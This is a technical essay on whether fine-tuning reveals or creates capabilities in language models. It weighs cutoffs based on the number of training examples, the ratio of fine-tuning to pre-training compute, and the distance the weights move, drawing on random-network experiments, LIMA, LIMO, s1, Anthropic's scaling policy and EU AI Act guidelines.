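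The method worked much less well when the task had no short rule. Zhong and Andreas trained networks to memorize 262,144 arbitrary key-value pairs. Fully trained networks recalled 80.5% of the values correctly, compared with 4.5% for networks in which only the embeddings were trained. The random layers contain no information about arbitrary pairs, so the trained parameters have to store all of it, and each stored only 0.41 bits, compared with 2.88 under full training.

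On simple children's stories, the network with random layers reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for full training. It assigned the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 7%, compared with 26% for full training. A fully trained network with 0.7 million weights did roughly as well as the network with random layers, which had about 10 million trainable numbers. The sentences from the network with random layers were mostly grammatical but made little sense, as in "Max cried and came to him."

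The problem about Beth's cookies depends on this kind of knowledge. The meanings of "dozen", "batch" and "share" are arbitrary facts about English. A random network might contain something that multiplies 4 by 24, but the trainer would have to supply the vocabulary.

Language ability recovers when researchers train more of the network. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, kept random values only for the weights that determine how much each token attends to earlier ones. The loss on educational web pages was 3.16, close to the 3.05 of a fully trained model. But they still trained most of the network, about 92% of the weights in one set-up. When they replaced attention with a fixed random mixture that ignored the content of the input, the loss rose to 4.08, and accuracy on a lookup task was 11%, compared with 100% for the standard model.

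Two other papers compare frozen random weights with frozen pre-trained ones. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares six random layers with six layers of the same width from Google's Gemma 4 31B. On one task the random layers stayed at chance for 50,000 training steps, and on copying and addition they allowed some learning but less than the pre-trained layers did. In *Memorization for Good* (2023), a pre-trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could efficiently memorize messages with 1,000 adjustable numbers, but a randomly initialized one could not. The starting weights seem to matter more when the trainer has less freedom.

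### Changing only the input

An experimenter can also leave the whole network unchanged and adjust what surrounds its input. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018, *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*) placed small pictures of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST set in the middle of a larger image and trained the pixels of the surrounding frame. The frame was the same for every digit and had about 266,000 adjustable numbers. They used the network's first ten ImageNet classes to represent the digits 0 to 9, whatever those classes originally meant.

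Networks trained on ImageNet classified 95% to 98% of new digits correctly. Their success didn't depend on digits resembling photographs, because they did about as well after the experimenters scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way. Five of the six untrained networks scored between 10% and 45%, and the sixth reached 93%. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the original training matters, but allowed that the untrained networks might have failed for a simple reason, such as badly scaled weights.

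That suspicion was largely right. In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, Englert and Lazić (2022) noticed that these networks contain normalization layers, which rescale signals using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so by default these layers have no effect. Englert and Lazić passed 50 images of random noise through each network to set the averages, then froze the whole network. They also blended each digit with the trained image instead of using the image as a frame around the digit. The table gives accuracy on new digits for the four networks that appear in both studies.

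| Network | Trained on ImageNet (Elsayed and colleagues) | Untrained (Elsayed and colleagues) | Untrained, normalization set (Englert and Lazić) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 97.5% | 45.4% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50V2 | 95.0% | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| ResNet-101V2 | 96.6% | 17.6% | 90.9% |
| ResNet-152V2 | 95.3% | 10.3% | 72.0% |

Noise images contain no information about digits, so the gains show how misleading a poorly prepared untrained network can be as a baseline. An evaluator who relied on the earlier figures would have credited ImageNet training with most of the success. The same caution applies to the 1.1% that Olmo's untrained counterpart scored on GSM8K, though lacking English is a much larger handicap than lacking an average. Digits are also an easy test. Ramanujan and colleagues mention networks that, after a search for a suitable architecture, reached about 92% on MNIST with every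 weight set to the same value.

For language models, the nearest equivalent of the frame is a soft prompt, a series of trained number lists placed before the embeddings of the input. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a one-layer transformer with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions, given the right soft prompt. They describe pre-training as optional in this sense. Their construction starts from n inputs xᵢ with known answers yᵢ, and turns each pair into one item of the prompt. For a new input x, the network then outputs approximately

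Σ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ),

where K is large when x is close to xᵢ and small otherwise. This is a weighted average of the known answers, in which the nearest examples count most. The prompt contains the answers, and the random network only has to compare and average.

The number of examples needed grows quickly with the complexity of the inputs. For functions with a bounded slope on inputs that vary in d independent ways, the squared error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the number of examples. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many examples when d is 1, and a million times as many when d is 10. A list of solved word problems would therefore cover other word problems poorly.

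### What feasible training leaves of the objection

Random networks can easily be trained to do tasks with a short, regular rule and a small vocabulary, such as long addition or balanced parentheses, and they can classify easy images. For these tasks, the objection is sound even when the trainer may adjust only the embeddings or the input. If an evaluator trains Olmo 3 7B's embeddings until the model can add ten-digit numbers, that is almost no evidence that pre-training gave it the capability, since a far smaller random network would have passed the same test.

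Networks with random weights can also be made to classify ImageNet images and translate text, but finding a suitable mask takes large amounts of labelled data and about as much computing as conventional training. Word problems are harder, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues' 395,000 exercises were not enough to teach the untrained counterpart both English and arithmetic.

Whether the objection still works when training must be feasible therefore depends on what counts as feasible. Premise 3 holds if a full pre-training run counts. If training is limited to a task-specific dataset and a modest computing budget, premise 3 still holds for addition but, on the evidence so far, is false for GSM8K.

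## Counting the training examples

Vergara-Browne and colleagues fine-tuned an untrained counterpart of Olmo 3 7B on 395,000 exercises, and it scored only 1.1% on GSM8K. If a pre-trained model learns to solve such problems from a few hundred exercises, it is natural to conclude that it already had most of the skill. The simplest cutoff is therefore a maximum number of training examples.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

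The rule draws on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues introduced in *LIMA* (2023). They reasoned that if a model learns nearly everything in pre-training and later training mainly selects a format, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune it.

To test this, they tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights, on exactly 1,000 prompts and responses. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. Human judges then compared the tuned model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They found its answer at least as good as GPT-4's for 43% of the prompts, and they tended to prefer its answers to those of a version of LLaMA 65B tuned on 52,000 examples. These models are long out of date, but the idea that 1,000 examples could be enough persists.

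LIMA argues that if a model already has the knowledge, a few examples will be enough. The cutoff relies on the converse, that if a few examples were enough, the model already had the knowledge. This holds only if a model without the knowledge would have failed to learn the task from the same examples. That is a safe assumption in LIMA's case, since nobody expects a network with random weights to learn English, or how to plan a trip, from 750,000 tokens, but it is less safe for other tasks.

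### Competition mathematics from about 1,000 examples

In 2025 two groups extended the idea from chat to hard mathematics. Both started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 32 billion weights, and tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) selected 817 problems from tens of millions. They discarded problems that a smaller mathematics model could solve in a few attempts and kept those that much stronger models often failed. For each problem they chose a solution that explained and checked its steps, and many of these solutions were written by another model. Fine-tuning on them raised the model's AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 problems from 59,000 and had a Google Gemini model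 write the solutions. Fine-tuning raised their model's score from 26.7% to 50.0%, and the score reached 56.7% when they also stopped the model from ending its reasoning too soon.

The same untuned model scored 16.5% and 26.7% on the same 30 problems. Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 attempts and chose tokens with some randomness, while Muennighoff and colleagues made one attempt and always took the most probable token. Differences in testing can therefore shift the starting score by ten percentage points, a quarter of the gain that Ye and colleagues report.

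Both groups also tuned the model on other datasets, with these results:

| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | Ye and colleagues |
| Selected problems | 817 | 57.1% | Ye and colleagues |
| Random part of NuminaMath, a public collection | 100,000 | 6.5% | Ye and colleagues |
| OpenThoughts, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 | 114,000 | 50.2% | Ye and colleagues |
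| None | 0 | 26.7% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Selected problems | 1,000 | 50.0% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Random problems from the pool | 1,000 | 36.7% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Problems spread evenly over subjects | 1,000 | 26.7% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3% | Muennighoff and colleagues |

Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised the score by anywhere from 0 to 23 points, while fine-tuning on 100,000 examples of one kind made the model worse. Training on the whole pool beat training on the selected 1,000 by 3.3 points, which is one problem on a 30-problem test.

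Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pre-training had already exposed the model to a great deal of reasoning and that their tuning "just activates it". This explanation fits the fact that their automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the selected solutions correct. A set of solutions that is nearly half wrong teaches mathematics poorly, but it can still show how to work through a problem at length.

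The best evidence about what the model already knew comes from *LIMO*, in which Ye and colleagues also tuned an older Alibaba model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. The older model has the same architecture and number of weights, but its pre-training data were poorer, particularly in mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model, and about 60% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 94.8%. The 817 examples were clearly not enough by themselves to produce the newer model's scores. The older model is a more informative control than a network with random weights, because it can read the problems and do some of the mathematics.

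The training examples may still have taught the model something. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough demonstrations can pass on behaviour that a model would not have produced on its own. In the answers that Ye and colleagues compared, the tuned Qwen model checked and corrected its own calculations, which the untuned model seldom did. The model may have already known the mathematics but learned the habit of checking from the examples.

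The counts of 817 and 1,000 also leave out earlier fine-tuning. Alibaba had already fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to follow instructions. Crediting the pre-trained network with 57.1% on AIME would require adding Alibaba's examples to the 817, but Alibaba has not published them.

### Accuracy that keeps rising

If later training only selects a format, performance should level off after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this prediction before *LIMO* and *s1* appeared. They tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy P kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly as a power law:

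P = c × D^(1/b),

where c and b depend on the model and the task. Suppose b is 5 and 100 examples give 20% accuracy. Then 1,000 examples give about 32%, and 10,000 give about 50%. Such a curve has no bend at which elicitation might end and teaching begin.

Raghavendra and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort Llama-3 8B's wrong answers on GSM8K by type of mistake, after tuning on 100, 1,000 or all 7,500 training problems. Formatting mistakes had largely stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification. *YUBI-STAG* (2026), a paper on training robots, still describes the strong form of the hypothesis as contested.

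Another of their experiments shows why LIMA provides little evidence about mathematics. They tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test and the other copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it chose the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time.

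However, rising accuracy doesn't prove that fine-tuning taught the model a new method. A model that can already do a calculation might do it more reliably after more practice, and its error counts would fall in the same way.

Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment with recent news is harder to explain as elicitation. They collected 100 events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's training data ends. The base model answered 8% of direct questions about these events correctly. After they tuned it on these questions and their answers, it got 65% right, which could be memorization alone. But its accuracy also rose from 12% to 37% on questions that required a further step and were not in the fine-tuning data. One event was that Miley Cyrus had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the further question was who that artist's father is.

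Under a cutoff of 100 examples, the base model would count as knowing about events that took place after its data ended. A single example can contain a whole fact, so needing only a few examples is no evidence that a model already knew the fact. Skills are different because a few solved problems can't contain the answers to all the others.

### Elicitation that takes a million examples

In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (Interconnects, 2025), Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3, defends the idea of elicitation but not the small example counts. Lambert compares training after pre-training to a Formula 1 season, in which teams start with a new car and then gain more speed from adjustments during the year than they gained from the new car. In the same way, Lambert's team raised the average test score of OLMoE Instruct, a smaller model, from 35 to 48 while leaving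 most of the pre-training unchanged.

Lambert thinks the intuition behind LIMA is right but that casual readers draw the wrong lesson from it. A few thousand examples can change a model's style and improve its results on some chat tests, but those gains do not always carry over to harder tasks. Lambert considers about a million prompts normal for excellent instruction tuning in industry. One objection is that datasets of this size teach new skills. OpenMathInstruct 2, a mathematics dataset, kept improving models with up to 14.3 million examples. Lambert answers that most of the improvement came early, as a power law also predicts. In the example above, the first 100 examples bring the model to 20%, and the next 900 add only 12 points.

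If Lambert is right, a model may need many examples to show a capability that it largely had already, so failing to show it within 1,000 examples is weak evidence that it was absent. Lambert admits that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and finds it often safer to assume that the skill appeared in pre-training. A developer can work on that assumption, but an evaluator can't because the tuning run is supposed to test it.

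### Naming the score in advance

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that the hypothesis set no required level of performance. A model might need very little to reach one score and a great deal to reach a higher one. They therefore restate the hypothesis in terms of the length of a computer program and include a target performance.

A cutoff on the number of training examples also needs a target score. Llama-3 8B reached 46.5% on GSM8K after training on 1,000 problems. Under a limit of 1,000 examples, it counts as having the capability if the target is 40% but not if the target is 60%, so an evaluator who chooses the target after seeing the score can reach either verdict.

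This reply defends the hypothesis against the objection that accuracy keeps rising, but it requires choosing a budget and a target. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose one combination, so they examine the whole range. For Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, they tuned on 8 examples, then 16, and so on up to 32,768, as well as on the full 395,000.

### Examples too few to teach the task

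The case for counting examples is strongest when the data make the task clear to a person but could not teach it to an untrained network. A 2024 experiment set up this situation with 256 tweets and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The task was to decide whether a tweet was positive or negative, which the model can do when told to. But the prompt only asked it to evaluate the text, so it had to infer the task from the labels.

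The experimenter trained a separate copy of the model with each of four kinds of label: "Positive" and "Negative", 1 and 0, the same digits swapped, and "Horizontal" for positive tweets and "Vertical" for negative ones. All four copies then classified French tweets correctly, although all the training tweets were in English. A network with random weights could not have learned French from those tweets, so at least the knowledge of French must have come from earlier training.

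*LIMO* contains a similar result. None of the 817 training problems was in Chinese, but the model's score on problems from a Chinese high school competition rose from 27.3% to 75.4% after tuning. Abilities that go beyond the training examples are better evidence than the number of examples, because the examples can't have supplied them.

The tweet experiment also shows how a low limit can miss an ability. When the experimenter changed the prompt to ask for the opposite of the evaluation, only the copies trained on the two natural sets of labels ever gave it. The copies trained on swapped digits or on "Horizontal" and "Vertical" never did, although they had the same starting weights, tweets and number of examples. An evaluator who had chosen one of these other label sets might have concluded that GPT-4o-mini could not reverse its judgement.

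### How few examples an untrained network needs

A cutoff should exclude the untrained counterpart, and whether a limit on examples does so depends on the task. On GSM8K even a limit of 395,000 seems to exclude it, but on easy tasks a limit of 1,000 is far too high. Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2017), in *LDMNet*, trained a small network from random weights on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, 100 of each digit. It classified between 93.4% and 96.7% of new digits correctly, depending on the training method. A score of 95% from a pre-trained model tuned on 1,000 digits is therefore no evidence that the model could recognize digits beforehand.

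The result does not hold for all images. Another network that Zhu and colleagues trained from scratch, on 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, reached only 42% to 49% accuracy. If a pre-trained model scored 95% after fine-tuning on the same photographs, much of that accuracy would very probably come from its pre-training. Even fewer photographs can be enough when there are only two, very different classes. Linse and Martinetz (2022), in *Large Neural Networks Learning from Scratch with Very Few Data*, trained a network with 140 million randomly initialized weights to tell airplanes from motorbikes. With 20 pictures of each, it reached up to 95% accuracy.

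Tasks that people find hard can also need few training examples. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a family of small networks that learn hard puzzles from about 1,000 examples without pre-training. One of them solved 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of difficult Sudoku puzzles. A simpler successor with 5 million weights, introduced in *Less is More* (2025), solved 87.4%. Sudoku has a few short rules and no vocabulary, which seems to matter more here than how hard people find it.

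The successor improved from 79.5% to 87.4% when its designers cut it from four layers to two, probably because the larger version overfitted the scarce data. A randomly initialized network with billions of weights might therefore do worse on the same puzzles than one with 5 million. If so, an evaluator who tested only the untrained counterpart of a large language model would overestimate how much a low count of training examples shows. For tasks with short rules, it would be sensible to also test a small network designed for the task.

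### What one example contains

The hardest requirement for a count to meet is that irrelevant changes should not change the verdict. In the tweet experiment, the model learned to produce a single token per example. In LIMA's data, the average response was 92 tokens for one source and 1,811 for another, and Ye and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens for a problem and its solution. A limit of 1,000 examples counts each of these as one example. Evaluators could also disagree about whether two wordings of the same problem are one example or two. Many MetaMath exercises, for example, are rewritten GSM8K problems.

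Counting tokens would account for differences in length and for an evaluator who splits one document into ten, but not for differences in content. A model learns less from a thousand tokens of repetition than from a thousand tokens of varied solutions.

The number of examples needed also depends on the training method. Zhu and colleagues reached 95.6% with 500 digits using their own method, which pushes the network towards simpler internal representations. The same network reached only 93.4% with 1,000 digits when trained by a standard method. A count therefore describes a model together with a training method, and a better method could lower the count for every model, including the untrained one.

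Rescaling a network's weights can leave every output the same but change how strongly each training step affects the outputs. The rescaled network may then need more or fewer training examples at the same learning rate. The evaluator can reduce this problem by searching over learning rates for each network.

A limit of a few hundred examples does well at including clear cases of hidden ability. About 100 examples should be enough to correct a model that does the sums but leaves out the hash marks, judging by the formatting mistakes that Raghavendra and colleagues counted.

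### What to record besides the count

A count of training examples is hard to interpret without the model's score on the same test before tuning and the target score that the evaluator set in advance. Interpreting it also requires a baseline, the score that a network without the capability reaches when trained on the same examples. An untrained version of the model can serve as that network, but an older model that handles language well and lacks the capability, like Qwen1.5 in *LIMO*, is better where one exists. The evaluator should report results for several numbers of examples.

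The record should state where the examples came from and how the evaluator chose them. Ye and colleagues used several models to help filter tens of millions of problems down to 817, and that filtering brought in knowledge that the number 817 does not reflect. The record should also include examples used to make decisions about training. Zhou and colleagues used 50 further prompts to decide when to stop training LIMA, so their model depended on 1,050 prompts. Because different sets of 1,000 problems gave such different AIME scores, an evaluator should repeat the run with several random selections of the same size.

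A full description of the training also includes the length of the examples in tokens, the training method and the number of passes over the data. Zhou and colleagues trained for up to 15 passes and Raghavendra and colleagues for three, a difference that a count of examples does not capture. Total compute reflects both the number of passes and the length of the examples. Muennighoff and colleagues needed 7 hours of processor time to tune on their selected 1,000 problems and 394 hours to tune on the whole pool of 59,000.

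## Comparing fine-tuning compute with pre-training compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs. The cutoff based on it is a ratio:

r = compute used for fine-tuning / compute used for pre-training.

Harding and Sharadin suggested a comparison of this kind without naming a limit.

### The ratio for Olmo 3 7B

The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. For a language model with P weights that trains on D tokens, the standard estimate is

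C ≈ 6 × P × D.

To process one token, the network uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition. Training then takes about four more operations per weight: two to pass the error back through the layers and two to work out how that weight should change. If the trainer updates every weight, the 6 and the P are the same in both stages and cancel:

r = (6 × P × D_tune) / (6 × P × D_pre) = D_tune / D_pre.

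Here D_tune counts a token again every time training passes over it.

Pre-training Olmo 3 7B took about 6 × 7 billion × 5.93 trillion, or 2.5 × 10²³, FLOP. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes it with three passes over 1,000 solved problems of 300 tokens each. That is 900,000 tokens and 3.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so r is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one part in 6.6 million. Ettinger and colleagues trained the model at 7,700 tokens per second on each graphics processor (GPU). At that speed, a single GPU would finish the fine-tuning in about two minutes and the pre-training in 24 years.

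Under the same assumptions about length and passes, tuning on all 395,000 MetaMath exercises gives an r of about 0.006%. The tuning that took Olmo 3 7B to 67.6% on GSM8K therefore probably used a tiny fraction of its pre-training compute.

Dividing fine-tuning tokens by pre-training tokens gives the compute ratio only for full fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed, so it skips most of the last two operations and reduces fine-tuning compute to about 4 × P × D. The ratio for the same examples is then about a third lower.

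### How much cheap tuning can buy

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared the compute needed to improve a model after its initial training with the benefit. They expressed the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute an unimproved model would have needed to reach the same score. They estimated the gains from other researchers' results, without running experiments, so most are rough lower bounds.

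| Improvement | Tuning cost as a share of original training compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | about 0.01% | over 13 on question answering |
| Tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | about 0.1% | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates |
| Tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | about 0.31% | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other language tests |
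| Tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 2.5% | about 10 on a range of tests |
| Tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 10% | about 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics |

The large gains in the table could come from efficient teaching as well as from eliciting an ability the model already had. Davidson and colleagues assume that the hypothetical extra compute would go on more general pre-training text, while the fine-tuning uses data chosen for the task. A thousand tokens about the right subject can teach a model more than a million general tokens, so fine-tuning with 0.1% more compute could match the gain from 20 times more pre-training compute even if the model lacked the ability beforehand.

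InstructGPT fits the idea of elicitation best, because its gains were concentrated in following instructions and did not extend to many other language tests. Toolformer fits it less well, even though its r is lower than InstructGPT's. A model that learns to send its sums to a calculator scores better on arithmetic without having had any hidden skill at it.

### One per cent and one third

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set an explicit limit on r, or something close to it. The policy required stricter security for a class of models called ASL-3. A model belonged to this class if it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to replicate itself, either immediately or after post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. Post-training here included prompts and software tools as well as fine-tuning.

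Anthropic wanted the class to reflect the model's "underlying knowledge and abilities" because someone who stole the weights could almost certainly remove the model's refusals for less than 1% of the training cost. The limit applied to the best techniques known at the time, and the company planned to test again every three months to keep up with improvements. A model could therefore move into the class without any change to its weights if someone found a better way to use the 1%. The limit comes from the first version of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a comprehensive rewrite, so the 1% may no longer apply.

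For Olmo 3 7B, 1% of pre-training is 59.3 billion tokens, or three passes over about 66 million examples. That is far more than is needed to correct an answer format. Midtraining, which more than doubled the model's average mathematics score, used 100 billion tokens, or 1.7% of pre-training. That gain would count as the pre-trained network's own ability under a 2% limit but not under a 1% limit. Since midtraining added structured exercises, at least some of the gain probably came from teaching.

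Regulators have used a much higher figure for a different purpose. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and having a copyright policy. Under the indicative threshold in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Olmo 3 7B, that would be about 2 trillion tokens.

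The European Commission expects a modification of that size to significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or risks. It chose a relative threshold to treat models of all sizes equally, since training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in them that few modifications may currently be large enough to meet the threshold. A spokesperson quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, said that businesses making only small changes should not be unduly burdened.

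The two limits are far apart. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model using 10% of its original training compute, and the tuned model can help design a toxic molecule. Under a 1% rule, that ability is not evidence about the original model. Under the one-third rule, the company isn't presumed to have made a new model either. The rules are compatible because the first concerns what a thief could elicit from the model, while the second concerns who must provide the required documentation. An evaluator therefore can't use the Commission's figure as the cutoff for elicitation.

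### A network trained on noise

Any limit on r excludes the untrained counterpart, because its pre-training compute is zero, which leaves r undefined. A network pre-trained on random characters is harder to exclude.

Suppose such a network has Olmo 3 7B's architecture and trains on 5.93 trillion random tokens. Since no token helps predict the next, the network can do no better than assign every token equal probability, which is roughly what it did before training. But its pre-training uses as much compute as the real Olmo's, so a 1% limit allows an evaluator to fine-tune either model on 59.3 billion tokens.

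Such a network could easily learn to add ten-digit numbers within that allowance, since Zhong and Andreas taught this to much smaller networks by training only the embeddings. The rule would then count addition as a capability the network had before tuning. Word problems are harder, but 59.3 billion tokens is about 170 times as many as the MetaMath run used, which leaves plenty for teaching the network English first. The Commission's one-third cutoff would allow the evaluator 2 trillion tokens, almost certainly enough to train a competent language model.

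A stricter limit of 0.01% looks better for this one task. The MetaMath run still fits within it, and the untrained counterpart solved almost no word problems after tuning on the same exercises. A network trained on noise would probably do about as badly. But the reason for choosing 0.01% would be that the untrained network failed, and someone had to tune it to find that out. For addition, 0.01% is 593 million tokens, which is probably still too many.

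A limit on r includes the clear cases of hidden ability. A model that does the arithmetic correctly but omits the hash marks needs perhaps 100 fine-tuning examples, and the compute for these is a far smaller fraction of pre-training compute than any proposed cutoff. The ratio is also fairly robust to some irrelevant changes. Splitting a document of ten problems into ten documents leaves the number of tokens practically the same, and rescaling a pair of weights does not change the compute per training step, although it may change how many steps the model needs.

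Irrelevant pre-training lowers r even if it barely changes the model. For a tuning run of 80 billion tokens on Olmo 3 7B, r is 1.3%. If the Allen Institute had first trained the model on another 5.93 trillion tokens of random characters, in steps so small that the weights hardly moved, r would be 0.7%. The model would be practically the same and the tuning identical, but the result would now fall within a 1% limit. So r depends partly on a model's history, and two practically identical models could receive different verdicts because one had more wasteful pre-training.

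The error can also go the other way. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which takes relatively little compute. The European Commission does not require providers to count the compute that trained the large model. If a distilled model took a tenth as much compute to train as a model with the same abilities trained on ordinary text, the same fine-tuning would give it ten times the ratio. Counting only the pre-training relevant to the task might repair the measure, but deciding which documents helped a network learn arithmetic is at least as hard as the original problem.

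The numerator similarly omits the compute used to train any model that wrote the fine-tuning data. Muennighoff and colleagues tuned a model on 1,000 solutions written by a Gemini model, and the tuning took little compute because Google had already trained Gemini. A low r in such a case shows that the tuning took little compute, but it doesn't show how much the model learned from the solutions.

### Reinforcement learning and the fixed percentage

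In 2023, most of the tuning that Davidson and colleagues surveyed used no more than 1% of pre-training compute. Reinforcement learning has since become much larger, and its compute is also harder to count. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides this compute into generating attempts, updating the weights and scoring the attempts. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per weight, and training on it takes 6. Suppose a model writes 32 million tokens of attempted solutions and the trainer uses a quarter of them for updates. Generation then takes 64 million operations per weight, and the updates take 48 million. Applying 6 × P × D only to the tokens used for updates would miss more than half of the total, even before adding the compute used for scoring.

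The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, shows the change in scale. Ettinger and colleagues pre-trained it for 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024, a total of about 40,700 GPU-days. After the first release, they continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. This continuation took 4,704 GPU-days, or about 12% of the pre-training total, not counting the earlier reinforcement learning.

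The share is smaller when measured in operations, because GPUs are idle more during reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI assumes that they run at 5% to 20% of peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% in pre-training. On that assumption, and with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the extra 21 days come to between 2% and 8% of the pre-training compute. This run exceeds 1% by either measure, but because the two shares differ, a cutoff has to specify whether it limits operations or money.

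Other developers have gone much further. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base model. That makes the ratio about 3, or nine times the Commission's threshold. Composer 2's figure includes further pre-training on computer code, so the ratio for reinforcement learning alone is lower. Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the compute for Composer 2's successor at 85%, a ratio of nearly 6. OpenAI moved in the same direction with GPT-5, which Epoch AI believes took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 partly because OpenAI focused on post-training, where extra compute brought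 better returns.

The best share of compute for reinforcement learning also depends on the total budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments in which the best share for a model of a given size grew with the budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model of training, in which the best share first rises and then falls as the budget grows, and pre-training always gets the most compute. If developers follow results like these, the ordinary value of r will keep changing for reasons unrelated to what the model learned in pre-training.

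A high ratio of fine-tuning compute to pre-training compute doesn't prove that fine-tuning taught the model a capability, either. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, more reinforcement learning kept raising the share of problems that models solved on a single try. But for all except the smallest models, the share they solved at least once in 16 tries stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Much of the compute apparently made the models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

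An evaluator who keeps the limit at 1% will therefore discard some results that reveal hidden ability, and will underestimate what a developer with a normal reinforcement learning budget could bring out. Raising the limit to 10% to cover such budgets would allow 593 billion tokens of tuning on Olmo 3 7B, almost four times as much text as its pre-training included from mathematical web pages. Tuning on that many tokens could teach the model mathematics from scratch.

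## Measuring how far the weights or the behaviour move

An evaluator could measure how much fine-tuning changes the model, rather than how many examples or how much compute it uses, and discount the result if the change is too large. Padding the model's pre-training with random characters would then no longer affect the verdict. The limit could apply to the distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning, the number of weights the trainer may change, or the change in the model's outputs.

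### Distance between weights

If someone lists the weights of Olmo 3 7B in a fixed order, the list describes a point in a space with 7 billion dimensions. Fine-tuning moves that point. The usual measure of how far it moves is the Euclidean distance,

distance = √[(w₁′ − w₁)² + (w₂′ − w₂)² + …],

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights before tuning and w₁′, w₂′ and so on are the weights after it.

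This measure misleads because rescaling a pair of weights can move them far without changing what the network computes. Suppose a network has a single unit, which computes a · max(0, wx). If both weights are 1, an input of 3 gives an output of 3. If w is 100 and a is 0.01, the output is 0.01 × 300, which is also 3. The two networks give the same output for every input, yet the distance between their weights is √(99² + 0.99²), or about 99.

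A very short move in the weights can also change the outputs a lot. Raising a from 0.01 to 0.02 in the second network moves the weights by only 0.01 but doubles every positive output. Doubling the first network's outputs the same way requires raising a from 1 to 2, a hundred times as far. A cutoff of 0.5 would accept the doubling in the second network and reject it in the first.

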